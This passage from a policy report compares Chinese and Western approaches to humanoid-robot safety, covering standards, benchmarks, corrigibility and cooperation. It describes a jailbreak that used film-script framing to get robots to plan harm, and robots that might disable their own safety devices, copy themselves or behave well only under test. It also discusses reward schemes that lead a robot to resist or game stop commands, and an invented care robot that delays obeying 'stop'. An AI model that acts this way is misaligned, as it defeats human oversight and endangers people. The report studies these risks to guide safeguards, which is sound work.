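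China has reason to worry about its dependence on foreign suppliers. MERICS found that most of the leading humanoid makers use hardware or software from the American chip company Nvidia. German and Japanese firms supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. US export controls have not focused on the kind of chip used inside robots, but MERICS warns that this could change.

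Supply can also affect physical safety. A hospital that could no longer get a replacement brake or a software repair might keep using a faulty robot. But changing suppliers is risky too. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer say China still relies heavily on imported force sensors. A new sensor that responds slightly later could make a previously safe grip dangerous, so each substitution requires new tests. Subsidies for domestic parts would improve safety more if they also paid for those tests.

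### Looking for the safety budget

Nobody can calculate safety's share of this spending from the published figures. The big funds do not separate robots from other technologies, let alone safety from other robot research. The totals they announce are also amounts they may invest over decades. Even with complete accounts, some spending would be hard to classify, because a better force sensor both improves a robot's grip and protects people's fingers.

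In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, invited projects on explainable AI that works reliably in new situations, including work on how embodied systems make decisions in complex surroundings. Such research could help decision security, but the aims that Hannas and colleagues quote concern learning and intelligence.

The Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *上海市2024年度“科技创新行动计划”新一代信息技术领域技术攻关（第一批）项目立项清单* lists projects the city approved in 2024. The first eight cover perception, learning, motion control, hands, arms, data, car production and soft robots. None has safety in its title, although the motion control project may well include collision avoidance. The list gives each project's leader and dates but not its funding.

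Chinese researchers regard safety as part of the field. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence included it among 15 main research directions in 2025, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer expect that list to help the government decide what to fund. The number of directions does not indicate how the money will be divided, since a dexterous hand costs far more to develop than a set of test questions.

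The grants acknowledged in safety papers are not enough to work out how much public money China spends on safety. Chinese public funders supported the survey in *Machine Intelligence Research*, for example, but an acknowledgement does not show how much of a grant paid for that paper or whether the funder chose the subject. Working out the total would require the government to publish budgets by purpose, with separate lines for testing, accident investigation and research on safer models.

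### Whether deployment makes robots safer

Much of the evidence suggests that officials value safety because it helps robots spread. They set numerical targets for deployment but rely on tests for safety. They reward regions and companies with outstanding results, which gives factory managers a reason to report successful installations but little reason to report near misses. MERICS concludes that the growth of capabilities is "vastly outpacing safety research". It cites an attempt to fill this gap, a roadmap for safe and trustworthy embodied intelligence that researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and East China Normal University proposed in September 2025.

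Deployment can also force companies to do safety work that they would otherwise postpone. When a robot hits a worker, a factory has to stop the line, treat the worker and find out what went wrong, whereas a laboratory can reset its simulator after a collision. Insurers will want accident records before they set a price. Once a state company has to answer for its own staff, it has a reason to pay for a black box and a reliable brake. Deployment would also reveal some kinds of misuse by tired or impatient people that research on paper could not.

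Deployment should reduce accidents that are frequent, visible and expensive for the company that owns the robot, such as dropped loads and collisions. It will do much less about a backdoor that nobody has triggered, an old person's growing dependence on a companion robot, or a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. These problems could go unnoticed during a six-month programme, and if the programme succeeded, they would then spread to many more sites. Research on them needs funding that does not depend on how many robots a province installs.

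MIIT could make the programme much more useful for safety by publishing each site's failures, injuries and hours worked. Chinese researchers could then calculate the accident rates they now lack.

### Warnings about moving too fast

Chinese officials have warned about the pace of growth, mainly because they fear wasting money. A representative of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said an overcrowded humanoid market could lead to overcapacity and less spending on research. The agency counts about 150 Chinese companies that make humanoids. CAICT warns that robot training grounds with vague aims and weak data may struggle to survive.

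Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer see the same economic danger: local governments, often heavily in debt from earlier projects, are competing to support robot companies and could duplicate one another's work. Electric cars went through a similar phase, which wasted a lot of money but also produced world-leading companies. Their paper assesses the policy's economic and strategic prospects, but not whether the robots are safe.

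In a 2026 survey reported by ChinaTechNews, only 23 per cent of Chinese companies were satisfied with the robots on offer. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. MERICS is also concerned about employment, especially for China's nearly 300 million migrant workers, many of whom have insecure jobs and little social protection. Chinese experts expect AI's risks to grow sharply as intelligent machines connect to systems such as power grids and military infrastructure.

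Price competition could make humanoid robots less safe. A typical industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, while the brokerage Guotai Securities puts the commercially viable price at 160,000, or two years of a worker's wages. To reach that price, companies already in a price war would have to cut costs by about half or more. They would be tempted to leave out duplicate sensors and backup brakes, particularly while the standards that might require them are still voluntary.

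## How the Chinese framing compares with Western alignment framings

Like Chinese writers, Western writers on robot safety worry about hackers, falls and privacy. Several also worry that a robot in good working order could pursue the wrong goal or resist people who try to correct it, a danger that Chinese documents on robots hardly mention. The usual summary, that China wants controllable robots while the West wants aligned ones, is partly true, but it leaves out Chinese alignment research, Western machine engineering and much of what both sides have written about keeping people in charge.

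### Hijacked robots and robots with the wrong aims

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile state or an artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with people's. In its main example, robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area.

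Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when general intelligence will arrive, but they want governments to act now because designs and standards are still easy to change. Their remedies are mostly ordinary engineering, and many would fit easily into a Chinese standards plan. They would keep general intelligence out of the software that steers mobile robots, allow updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, and limit the grip and reach of elder-care robots so that they cannot pinch people. They would also give a robot only the abilities its job requires, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do less harm than a hacked humanoid.

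In *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones. The causes of accidents they list include misspecified goals and misaligned behaviour alongside broken hardware, so alignment is one problem among several. They also examined American, British and EU law and found the largest gaps in how it covers economic and social risks, including people's attachment to robots.

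Another gap concerns robots that keep learning, because safety tests generally rely on a machine behaving as it did when inspectors approved it. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine "at all times". Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting the machine's movements as it works, sending it a new model or something else, and who is supposed to do it. The Chinese science ministry's ethics guidelines leave similar questions open.

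*AI robots can go rogue*, by Fazl Barez (2026), one of Perlo's co-authors, reports that AI-controlled robots refused direct orders such as "hit that person" but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. Given such a request, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as good places for an explosive. "Going rogue" here means obeying the wrong person, not developing a goal of its own. Barez proposes making safety independent of the model, with zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

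In *Building safe physical AI*, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson (2026) go furthest in considering risks beyond everyday accidents. They fear that a misaligned robot with access to its own hardware could remove its safety devices, or that robots could build copies of themselves. Switching off a misbehaving fleet might require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They also expect advanced robots to recognise simulators as test environments, which would make simulated tests less reliable.

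Much of this extrapolates from language models, because today's robots still struggle with tasks such as tying a rubbish bag. Alt and colleagues were also launching a laboratory, Convergent Robotics, to work on these risks, so they had a reason to stress how neglected the subject is. They admit that researchers don't yet know which questions to ask.

### Functional safety in Western engineering

Western engineers were working to prevent robot injuries long before anyone applied the word "alignment" to AI. In their field, functional safety, they estimate how often a protective function will fail when someone needs it. The international standards IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 grade these functions by reliability. At Performance Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

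Engineers also distinguish between three ways of stopping a machine: cutting the power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled halt and then cutting the power, or halting it and leaving the power on. The right choice depends on the machine. A saw should lose power quickly, while a robot holding a patient needs brakes that can support the patient's weight.

The EU's Machinery Regulation belongs to this tradition. Perlo and colleagues note that the regulation covers emergency stops and the danger of being trapped in a machine, and also mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The tradition extends beyond the West. Chinese engineers also calculate safe distances from ISO specifications, and factory safety officers in Germany and China probably have more in common with each other than with alignment researchers in either country.

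Alt and colleagues point out that the older standards aim mainly to prevent forceful collisions, so most jobs that involve contact still require fences or similar equipment. Care robots can't work behind fences because they have to touch people to do their job.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

In 2009 roboticists said they could not program Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws were in English. Language models removed that obstacle. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, gave robots "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that a model reads before it judges an order. The Google DeepMind team produced most of the rules automatically:

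1. A model looks at an ordinary picture from a home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator makes the change.
2. The model invents a situation and several orders to go with the new picture, some harmless and some harmful. It also writes rules that would prevent the harmful ones.
3. The researchers assemble the rules into a constitution, and an automatic process amends it to allow for exceptions.
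4. A model uses the constitution to judge new orders, and the researchers compare its answers with people's.

Judgements made under the best constitution matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time. Amendments raised another constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. DeepMind calls this score an "alignment rate", but it measures agreement about whether an order is desirable, so a robot could score well and still pursue a different goal when it acts.

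Sermanet and colleagues don't propose one constitution for every robot, because rules have to suit different laws and cultures. For example, a Chinese nursing home could write its own and require a robot to call a relative before a doctor. Anyone could read that rule and object to it, which is much harder with values that exist only in a model's internal settings.

The questions in this project became the first ASIMOV benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added videos and tests of a robot's physical limits, and drew its injury scenarios from American hospital records. The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did much worse at applying a robot's limits, such as a rule against lifting more than 20 kilograms, to objects in a picture, and every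 model broke the limits in more than 30 per cent of cases.

Training one DeepMind model on just 200 examples lowered its violation rate below those of all the other models. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because a robot often needs a small model that can run on board.

DeepMind's newer models do much better. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reproduces the results that DeepMind published in July 2026.

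| Model | Followed safety instructions | Detected people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

DeepMind had released ER 1.6 in April, so its robotics model improved greatly in about four months. But a 7 per cent error rate on proximity questions is still far from one dangerous failure in a million hours. The two measures are not directly comparable, since one is per question and the other per hour, but no machine inspector would accept the model as a worker's only protection.

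Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety layers that run from reasoning about consequences down to separate collision-avoidance systems. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare.

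The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing conduct. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities matter for supervision, but a robot that asks for help when uncertain may still ignore a person's interruption when it is confident.

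*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. Robot engineers accept automatic restarts after some protective stops, but a person has to reset the machine after an emergency stop, because whoever pressed the button may have seen a danger that the robot cannot detect.

### Corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation

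A corrigible system lets people stop it, change its goals or replace its model, and does nothing to prevent or discourage them. This is difficult to achieve because a system cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out this problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*.

Suppose a care robot earns 10 points for each lift it completes and none for a lift it abandons. Halfway through a lift, a carer says "stop". The developers can also award points for obeying, but any number of points creates a problem.

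| Points for obeying | What training would favour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Finishing the lift before stopping, or lifting when no carer is present |
| 10 | Neither obeying nor finishing, since they are worth the same |
| 15 | Obeying, and also provoking more stops, for instance by jerking the sling |

Ten points gives the robot no reason to keep its microphone working, even though that number seems right. Soares and colleagues found a similar flaw in the mathematical version of this solution. A penalty for late stops would not fix this either, because the robot could avoid the penalty by starting lifts when nobody is there to interrupt.

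Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, and then pursues that goal competently in new conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

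The reward for reaching the coin was correct, so this is different from reward hacking. The training levels gave the agent no way to tell the two goals apart. A care robot could have the same problem if every resident in its training wanted to get up at seven. It might learn to empty beds by half past seven instead of helping people who were ready to get up, as its developers intended. The mistake would show the first time a resident wanted to sleep in.

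An emergency stop serves a different purpose from alignment or corrigibility. It interrupts the robot's movement whatever the model's goal is, and leaves that goal unchanged. It also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. Corrigibility also covers how the robot behaves before and after the stop, including whether it avoids the person with the button, accepts retraining, or later resumes the same task. A robot with an excellent emergency stop could therefore still be hard to correct. Brake failure could also cause even a perfectly obedient robot to hurt someone.

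Corrigibility also helps when a robot has the wrong goal. Once someone complains that the robot is emptying beds, its developers can retrain it to correct the habit, which is harder if the robot resists. But people first have to discover the mistake, and a robot with the wrong goal may behave perfectly for months in familiar conditions.

### Danger, remedy, time, responsibility and proof

The table separates Western alignment research from Western machine engineering because combining them would hide the similarity between Chinese and Western engineers. Each of the three columns describes a tendency, with exceptions.

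| | Chinese official and engineering texts on robots | Western alignment texts | Western machine engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Attackers, faulty parts, wrong decisions, emotional dependence | Wrong goals, resistance to correction, hijacked models | Hazardous movement and failed safety functions |
| Remedy | Technical limits, standards, records, human takeover | Better training and tests, corrigibility, limits on capability | Guards, force limits, reliable stops |
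| Time horizon | Products now on sale and standards due by about 2028 | From present-day trickery to general intelligence at an unknown date | The working life of a machine |
| Responsible party | Mainly companies, with duties for developers and users | Model developers and governments, with liability often unsettled | Manufacturers and the firms that install machines |
| Proof required | Test reports, compliance with a clause, traceable records | Good behaviour in new conditions and when the model detects no test | Failure rates, inspection, certification |

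The biggest difference is in the evidence of safety required. Chinese robot standards require a robot to pass tests, while Western alignment researchers also want to know whether it behaved well because it was being tested. TC260 has warned of such behaviour, but Chinese robot standards do not yet account for it.

Machine engineers also have difficulty estimating how often an AI model will fail. They can make this estimate for a brake because they have tested thousands of similar brakes and know how the parts wear out. A model that interprets speech and pictures can fail in far more ways, and a software update may change all of them at once. Perlo and colleagues note that engineers cannot test such systems exhaustively and increasingly rely on statistics.

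Chinese and Western writers are closer on responsibility than their legal systems might suggest. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the user, the manufacturer or the software developer should pay, much as Li Zhi and Chen Yingying do for household robots in China. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers one possible answer by making a designated company responsible while a car drives itself. A similar rule for care robots would let an injured resident claim against one company, which could then recover money from its suppliers.

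Vermeer and colleagues give the government a larger role. They want dedicated institutions for robots and cite American aviation regulators as precedents. China already has several committees and ministries working on robots, so it needs agreement among them more than it needs a new institution.

### A care robot that begins to delay

In this invented case, a nursing home receives a care robot in January. The robot lifts residents out of bed in a sling, and each night it adjusts its model using the day's recordings so that it finishes its round sooner. At first, it halts within half a second when a carer says "stop". By June it takes three seconds, although the red emergency button still works immediately.

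The delay has at least four possible causes. The model may have become larger and slower, or someone may have tampered with it. The robot may have learned that stopping suddenly makes the sling swing, so it waits for a steadier moment. Or it may have learned that only completed lifts count towards its target.

An inspector using the Chinese approach would begin by measuring the delay. If the planned mechanical safety standard includes a half-second limit on spoken stops, the robot will fail it. The robot's identity number and logs would help the inspector find out which update caused the change and who installed it. The duties that the science ministry sets for learning robots would give the developer a reason to investigate, and security engineers would check the microphone, the model and the motor commands for interference. These checks would probably find a slow processor or an intruder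 quickly.

They could easily miss a problem with the robot's goal. If the standard covers only the red button, the robot passes. Even if it also covers spoken commands, the developer may simply penalise late stops until the robot responds in half a second again. Everyone would then consider the problem fixed, but the robot might start lifting residents just after the carer leaves the room. SafeVLA's method would have a similar weakness here, because it would count late stops and keep their average below a limit.

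A researcher trained in Western alignment would start by asking what behavior the target rewards. They would predict lifts without witnesses, and would check whether the robot stops faster during an announced test than on an ordinary morning. But they might pay too little attention to how to get the woman in the sling down safely, which a theory of the robot's goals doesn't explain. If they expect disobedience, they could also mistake the effects of an overloaded chip for it.

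The DeepMind tests would be of limited use. A robot that lifts people cannot keep a metre away from them, so a high score for detecting people nearby would not show that it handles them safely. The ban on safety-critical uses should keep the ER 2 model out of this nursing home. RAND's suggested limits on grip and reach would make an injury less severe. Its rule about updating by cable would keep out some attackers but would not affect a robot that learns from its own recordings.

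A machine safety engineer would focus on the red button and the brakes, and would probably treat the spoken command as a convenience. This makes sense when designing the robot, because people should never depend on speech recognition in an emergency. But it would not explain the June delay, which may be the first sign that something has gone wrong with the robot's learning.

An investigation that draws on all three approaches could go like this:

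1. Take the robot off lifting duty, so that no resident is at risk during the tests.
2. Put January's model back on the same hardware. If the delay remains, look for a fault in the hardware or the network.
3. If the delay disappears, return to June's model and test it with an empty sling and with a weighted dummy. Say "stop" at different points in the lift. A delay only when a heavy load is swinging suggests that the robot is avoiding a jolt. A delay that grows towards the end of every lift, even with an empty sling, suggests that it has learned to finish first.
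4. Repeat the tests without announcing them, with the carer sometimes in the room and sometimes behind the door. Check whether the robot's behaviour depends on who is watching.
5. Correct the training, freeze the model and test it again before it lifts anyone.

The last step takes many trials, because the developer needs about 3,000 punctual stops in a row to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one stop in a thousand is late. If the robot changes its model that night, the evidence applies to a model it no longer uses. A nursing home that wants this kind of evidence would have to switch off nightly learning, at least for lifting and stopping.

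A simpler protection could work in the meantime. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends software checks on a robot's physical limits, permissions and time-outs, and an independent emergency stop. In the nursing home, a separate controller could detect the word "stop" and bring the sling to a controlled halt if the model hadn't within half a second. This would protect the residents but wouldn't explain the delay, so the developer would still have to investigate it.

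The harmless explanation would also matter, because a robot that waits for the sling to steady has begun deciding for itself when to obey, even if it may be right to wait. The carers should know about that exception, and the developers should decide how long it may last.

### Testing the contrast between control and alignment

The contrast shows most clearly in where each side discusses disobedience. TC260's framework covers disobedient models and robots in separate parts, while Alt et al. and Vermeer et al. connect the two directly. Chinese-led surveys contain little about a robot's goals, and the Chinese standards treat stopping a robot mainly as a hardware matter.

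The tests differ in a similar way. In one ASIMOV question, someone orders a superintelligent AI with robot bodies to make as many paper clips as possible, and one of the answer options is to take over the world's economy. The Chinese household benchmarks cover knives, stoves and power sockets. Those tests are much more useful for a robot that someone might buy next year, but they reveal little about what a far more capable system would do with an unlimited goal.

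The Chinese, German and American benchmarks all lack a stop test, so its absence from the Chinese ones is weak evidence of a difference in framing. The number of Chinese papers on attackers is also weak evidence, because Barez and many American researchers study attacks too.

Chinese alignment research is the first serious problem for the contrast between control and alignment. In *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey led from Peking University, Ji, Qiu and colleagues name four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Yang Yaodong, whose group developed SafeVLA, is a co-author. These researchers treat control as part of alignment, so asking whether China prefers one to the other makes little sense. The Xiuhu specialists also used the word "alignment" broadly.

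Alt and colleagues, who wrote one of the most alignment-minded Western texts on robots, rely partly on Chinese research. They base their account of a robot's vulnerabilities on a survey by "Li et al." whose layers match those of the Fudan-led survey. They also cite results from IS-Bench, which a Shanghai researcher helped write, to show that making a robot reason about safety can make it worse at completing tasks.

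Chinese official texts, including TC260's framework, the science ministry's guidelines and the Qiushi essay, also discuss loss of control in terms that Western alignment researchers would recognise. Of these three, only the guidelines are specifically about robots.

Several Western organisations put human control first. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that code, the care robot should stop without delay when told to, even if that leaves its round unfinished.

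The draft is evidence of what Microsoft wants but not of how its models behave, because the company had not yet used it in training. Microsoft planned a revision to guide development from 2027. The EU's Machinery Regulation is stronger evidence because it is law and covers actual machines. Barez's zones and brakes and RAND's limits on robot hardware support the same conclusion.

Much of the contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document. A Chinese standard for walking speed will seem more practical than an American essay about robots that build copies of themselves. The gap is smaller between documents of the same kind. Chinese and European machine rules both deal with emergency stops. Barez's article and that of Weng Chunlu, the Central Party School student, both recommend a physical cut-off independent of the software.

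Some difference remains after that correction. In the West, RAND and researchers at several universities and new laboratories have written about robots and loss of control together. In China, Weng and the Xiuhu speaker Tian Chen have done so most directly. Chinese ministries and committees have covered both subjects, but mostly in separate chapters or documents. The mandatory humanoid standards could start to connect them by requiring manufacturers to repeat the stop test after a robot has spent several months learning on the job.

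## Where China and Western countries could cooperate or part ways

Chinese and Western engineers already write robot standards together at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Agreeing on how to test robots is the most promising form of further cooperation, because both sides need the tests and most would reveal few secrets. Better tests would do much less to settle disputes over supply chains, remote access to Chinese-made robots, or military and police robots.

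### An international standard for robots that balance

ISO's robotics committee, which has 33 participating members and a Swedish secretariat, has a working group on the safety of robots that must actively keep their balance, such as two-legged humanoids. By June 2026 the group's draft, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee consultation stage. It still had no publication date in September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a French guide for companies that want to buy humanoids. Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

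The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, so it would apply to the humanoid on the battery line but not to a care robot in a nursing home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, so the humanoid could fall outside the standard whenever an operator drives it remotely.

ISO's public pages don't name the group's members, so it is hard to tell how much Chinese engineers contribute to this draft. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, a page on an anonymous website, names an Agility Robotics employee as project leader and a Boston Dynamics employee as chair. If that is correct, employees of US-based companies are leading work on the safety standard for a product made mostly in China.

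Chinese experts lead other projects in the same committee. A Chinese-led team wrote the first international standard for testing how legged robots move, which ISO published around the end of August 2026. China Central Television's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) reports that the standard covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, and assesses how well a robot perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. China also leads a project on datasets for humanoid robots, which ISO lists as a working draft. Its requirements include data quality, security and privacy.

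Qiao Bo, who convened the group behind the legged-robot standard, explained its commercial value in Economic Daily's *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026). Qiao said companies used to test their robots in their own ways and countries set different thresholds, which created invisible "technical barriers" and added the cost of repeated tests. A Chinese certification scheme for robots already uses the new standard's measures. The team has also applied for international patents on the main test techniques and equipment, so a foreign laboratory may have to pay a Chinese patent holder to run an international test. Reasonable licence terms would avoid much of the resentment this could cause.

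### Singapore's invitation and Japan's checklist

The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), from the US-based standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, offers another opportunity for cooperation. It follows a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives and identifies gaps in standards for data and privacy, AI reliability, workplace safety, cooperation between different robots, and certification. It treats China's standards and large robot fleets as useful experience for other countries and invites partners from anywhere, but no Chinese body has publicly joined the project so far.

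The paper's main technical argument is that one inspection before sale is not enough for a robot that keeps learning. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say that a model with 95 per cent accuracy in a laboratory often falls to 60 per cent in the field. They cite no study for those figures, but a drop is plausible because floors in the field are uneven and people get in the way. They recommend repeated checks after sale, "black box" recorders, and certificates limited to a particular setting, such as a hospital ward.

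Singapore also has experience with robots from different manufacturers working in the same building. In 2018, such robots blocked one another in the corridors of Changi General Hospital because they had no common protocol, which led to open-source software for coordinating them. A hospital with Chinese and American robots would need similar coordination for emergencies. The white paper repeats Singaporean advice to tell workers whether each emergency button stops a zone, part of a system or the whole system. A nurse who thinks one button stops every robot could walk in front of one that is still moving.

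Japan's AI Safety Institute published a more detailed document in July, AI セーフティ・インスティテュート's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026). It draws on trials of a restaurant robot and a remotely supervised delivery robot, and sets out nine things to evaluate:

- physical safety
- sensible behaviour in the setting, such as not waiting in front of an emergency exit
- stability
- suitable human involvement
- privacy
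- whether people can explain what the robot did
- whether records allow them to check it afterwards
- sound perception and judgement
- suitable interaction with people

The entry on human involvement warns that a robot may start again while the danger is still there if nobody has defined when it may resume work after a person steps in. A simple stop test would miss this problem. The institute also warns that an attacker could steal the authority to take over the robot.

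Chinese drafters could use this list with few changes, because it covers many of the same concerns as the science ministry's ethics guidelines. But it gives almost no numerical limits, and the institute says the list guarantees neither safety nor compliance with the law. This edition also leaves out vision-language-action models, which many new humanoids use. The working group's members are all Japanese organisations or companies, but the group studied Chinese policy, including version 2.0 of TC260's framework. It finished before version 3.0 came out.

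### Accepting each other's test results

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. At its first meeting, Zhou called for exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China. Under such an arrangement, a regulator in Berlin would accept a Shanghai laboratory's test report on a robot without requiring a second test.

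Zhou was speaking about AI in general. The six priorities that TC260 published for 2026 a few days later include agents and human-like services but not embodied AI. Mutual recognition would also require the two laboratories to use the same method, let outsiders inspect their work, and agree on what happens when a certified product injures someone.

Countries already accept each other's test results for ordinary electrical equipment. Under the IECEE CB scheme, manufacturers can use one laboratory's test report when they apply for approval in dozens of countries, including China. This works because a test for electric shock gives nearly the same result everywhere. Testing how a robot responds to "stop" could become as repeatable if every laboratory used the same load, floor and command, but it is much harder to standardise a test of how it responds to a confused old man at night.

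The membership of Zhou's group could be an obstacle. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and another from the national cybersecurity emergency team. Western governments might accept a crash test from a laboratory that reports to these bodies, but they would be less willing to accept its assurance that a robot has no hidden remote access. CAICT has also usually published its AI safety results without naming the products, which would have to change because buyers need to know which robot a certificate covers.

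### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments also have direct channels. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

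Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. No published text from either meeting appears to mention robots.

The incident channel could still be valuable for robots. Suppose a faulty update made thousands of Chinese-made robots in American warehouses swing their arms at once. Officials in Washington might suspect an attack like the one Vermeer and colleagues describe. A quick message from Beijing with the manufacturer's name, the update's version and instructions for reversing it could prevent a much larger crisis. The two governments would first have to agree that accidents with machines count as AI incidents, and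 name the engineers who would respond.

Cooperation through global institutions is less likely. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. AI Safety in China reports that when the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI with two Chinese members, the United States called it "a significant overreach". Technical committees avoid most of this dispute because their members can agree on a robot's stopping distance without agreeing on who should govern AI.

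### Accident reports, stop tests and hazard benchmarks

The table sets out what three possible projects would involve for each side.

| Project | Side | Would give | Would gain | Would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared accident reports | China | Records from the world's largest humanoid fleet | Early warning of faults found abroad; trust among foreign buyers | Injuries, hours worked and software versions |
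| | Western countries | Records from their own sites; experience of investigating machine accidents | Evidence about the robots they import | Faults that injured people could cite in court |
| Stop and takeover tests | China | Many robot models and test sites | A test method it still lacks; fewer repeat tests for exports | Stopping times, and who can control a robot remotely |
| | Western countries | Long experience with safety functions | A way to check imported robots | The same facts about their own robots |
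| Common hazard benchmarks | China | Matched safe and dangerous tasks; measures of near misses | Scenarios based on foreign injury records | Failure rates of named products |
| | Western countries | Those scenarios; tests of whether a robot asks for help | Wider coverage at lower cost | Failure rates, and weaknesses that attackers could copy |

China's contribution to accident reporting would matter most. A Chinese industry report put the country's share of humanoid shipments at 97 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes*. Without Chinese records, Western researchers can't learn much about how often humanoids hurt people. The Japanese guide is a good starting point for a common reporting form, as it recommends recording when and why a safety device acted, how the robot resumed, what the AI produced, which command reached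 the motors, and whether a person intervened.

Security law makes it harder to share accident reports across borders. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report security flaws in network products to MIIT within two days, and bar people who find undisclosed flaws from passing them to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Sharing an accident report that described such a flaw could break those rules. Western companies also have reason to withhold reports, since a frank one could become evidence in a lawsuit. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore found no shared procedure for using data after an incident, even among companies working on the same site.

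Aviation shows that cooperation on accidents is possible but may be limited. American investigators helped China read the flight recorders of a China Eastern airliner that crashed in 2022, even though relations were poor. Three years later, the Chinese aviation authority declined to release its findings, citing national security. A scheme for sharing data on robot accidents should therefore begin with basic information that both sides would keep publishing if relations worsened, such as the type of robot, hours worked, kind of injury and broad cause.

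Stop tests are the best place to begin cooperating. Chinese standards bodies and the ISO group both have to decide how a balancing robot should stop, and stopping times are unlikely to be trade secrets. Laboratories in Beijing and Munich could test the same three robots with the same loads and compare the results. Matching results would give each side a reason to trust the other's reports, while differences would show engineers a flaw in the method before anyone relied on it.

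Takeover tests are more sensitive, because a maker that can halt a dangerous fleet from its headquarters has remote access to every robot in it. Chinese officials who want people to be able to intervene may see this access as a safety feature, while an American hospital may see it as a way for a Chinese company to control its machines. A joint test could make the arrangement safer by requiring the maker to list every remote channel and show that the hospital can close them. Some makers would resist, because they also use those channels for repairs and for collecting training data.

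Shared hazard benchmarks need the least diplomacy. Chinese and Western researchers already publish their own, and the German team of Chang and colleagues tested Chinese models without an agreement between governments. But developers can train on open tests, so a neutral organisation, perhaps in Singapore, could keep some tasks secret and run them on robots from both sides. This would help researchers and buyers but would not bind anyone.

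### Fears about Chinese robots

Some Western fears concern ordinary security flaws. The Japanese guide cites a researcher who found that outsiders could take control of restaurant robots made by the Chinese company Pudu, and others who found that hackers could access the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs home robots. Western products have similar flaws too, and companies can fix them.

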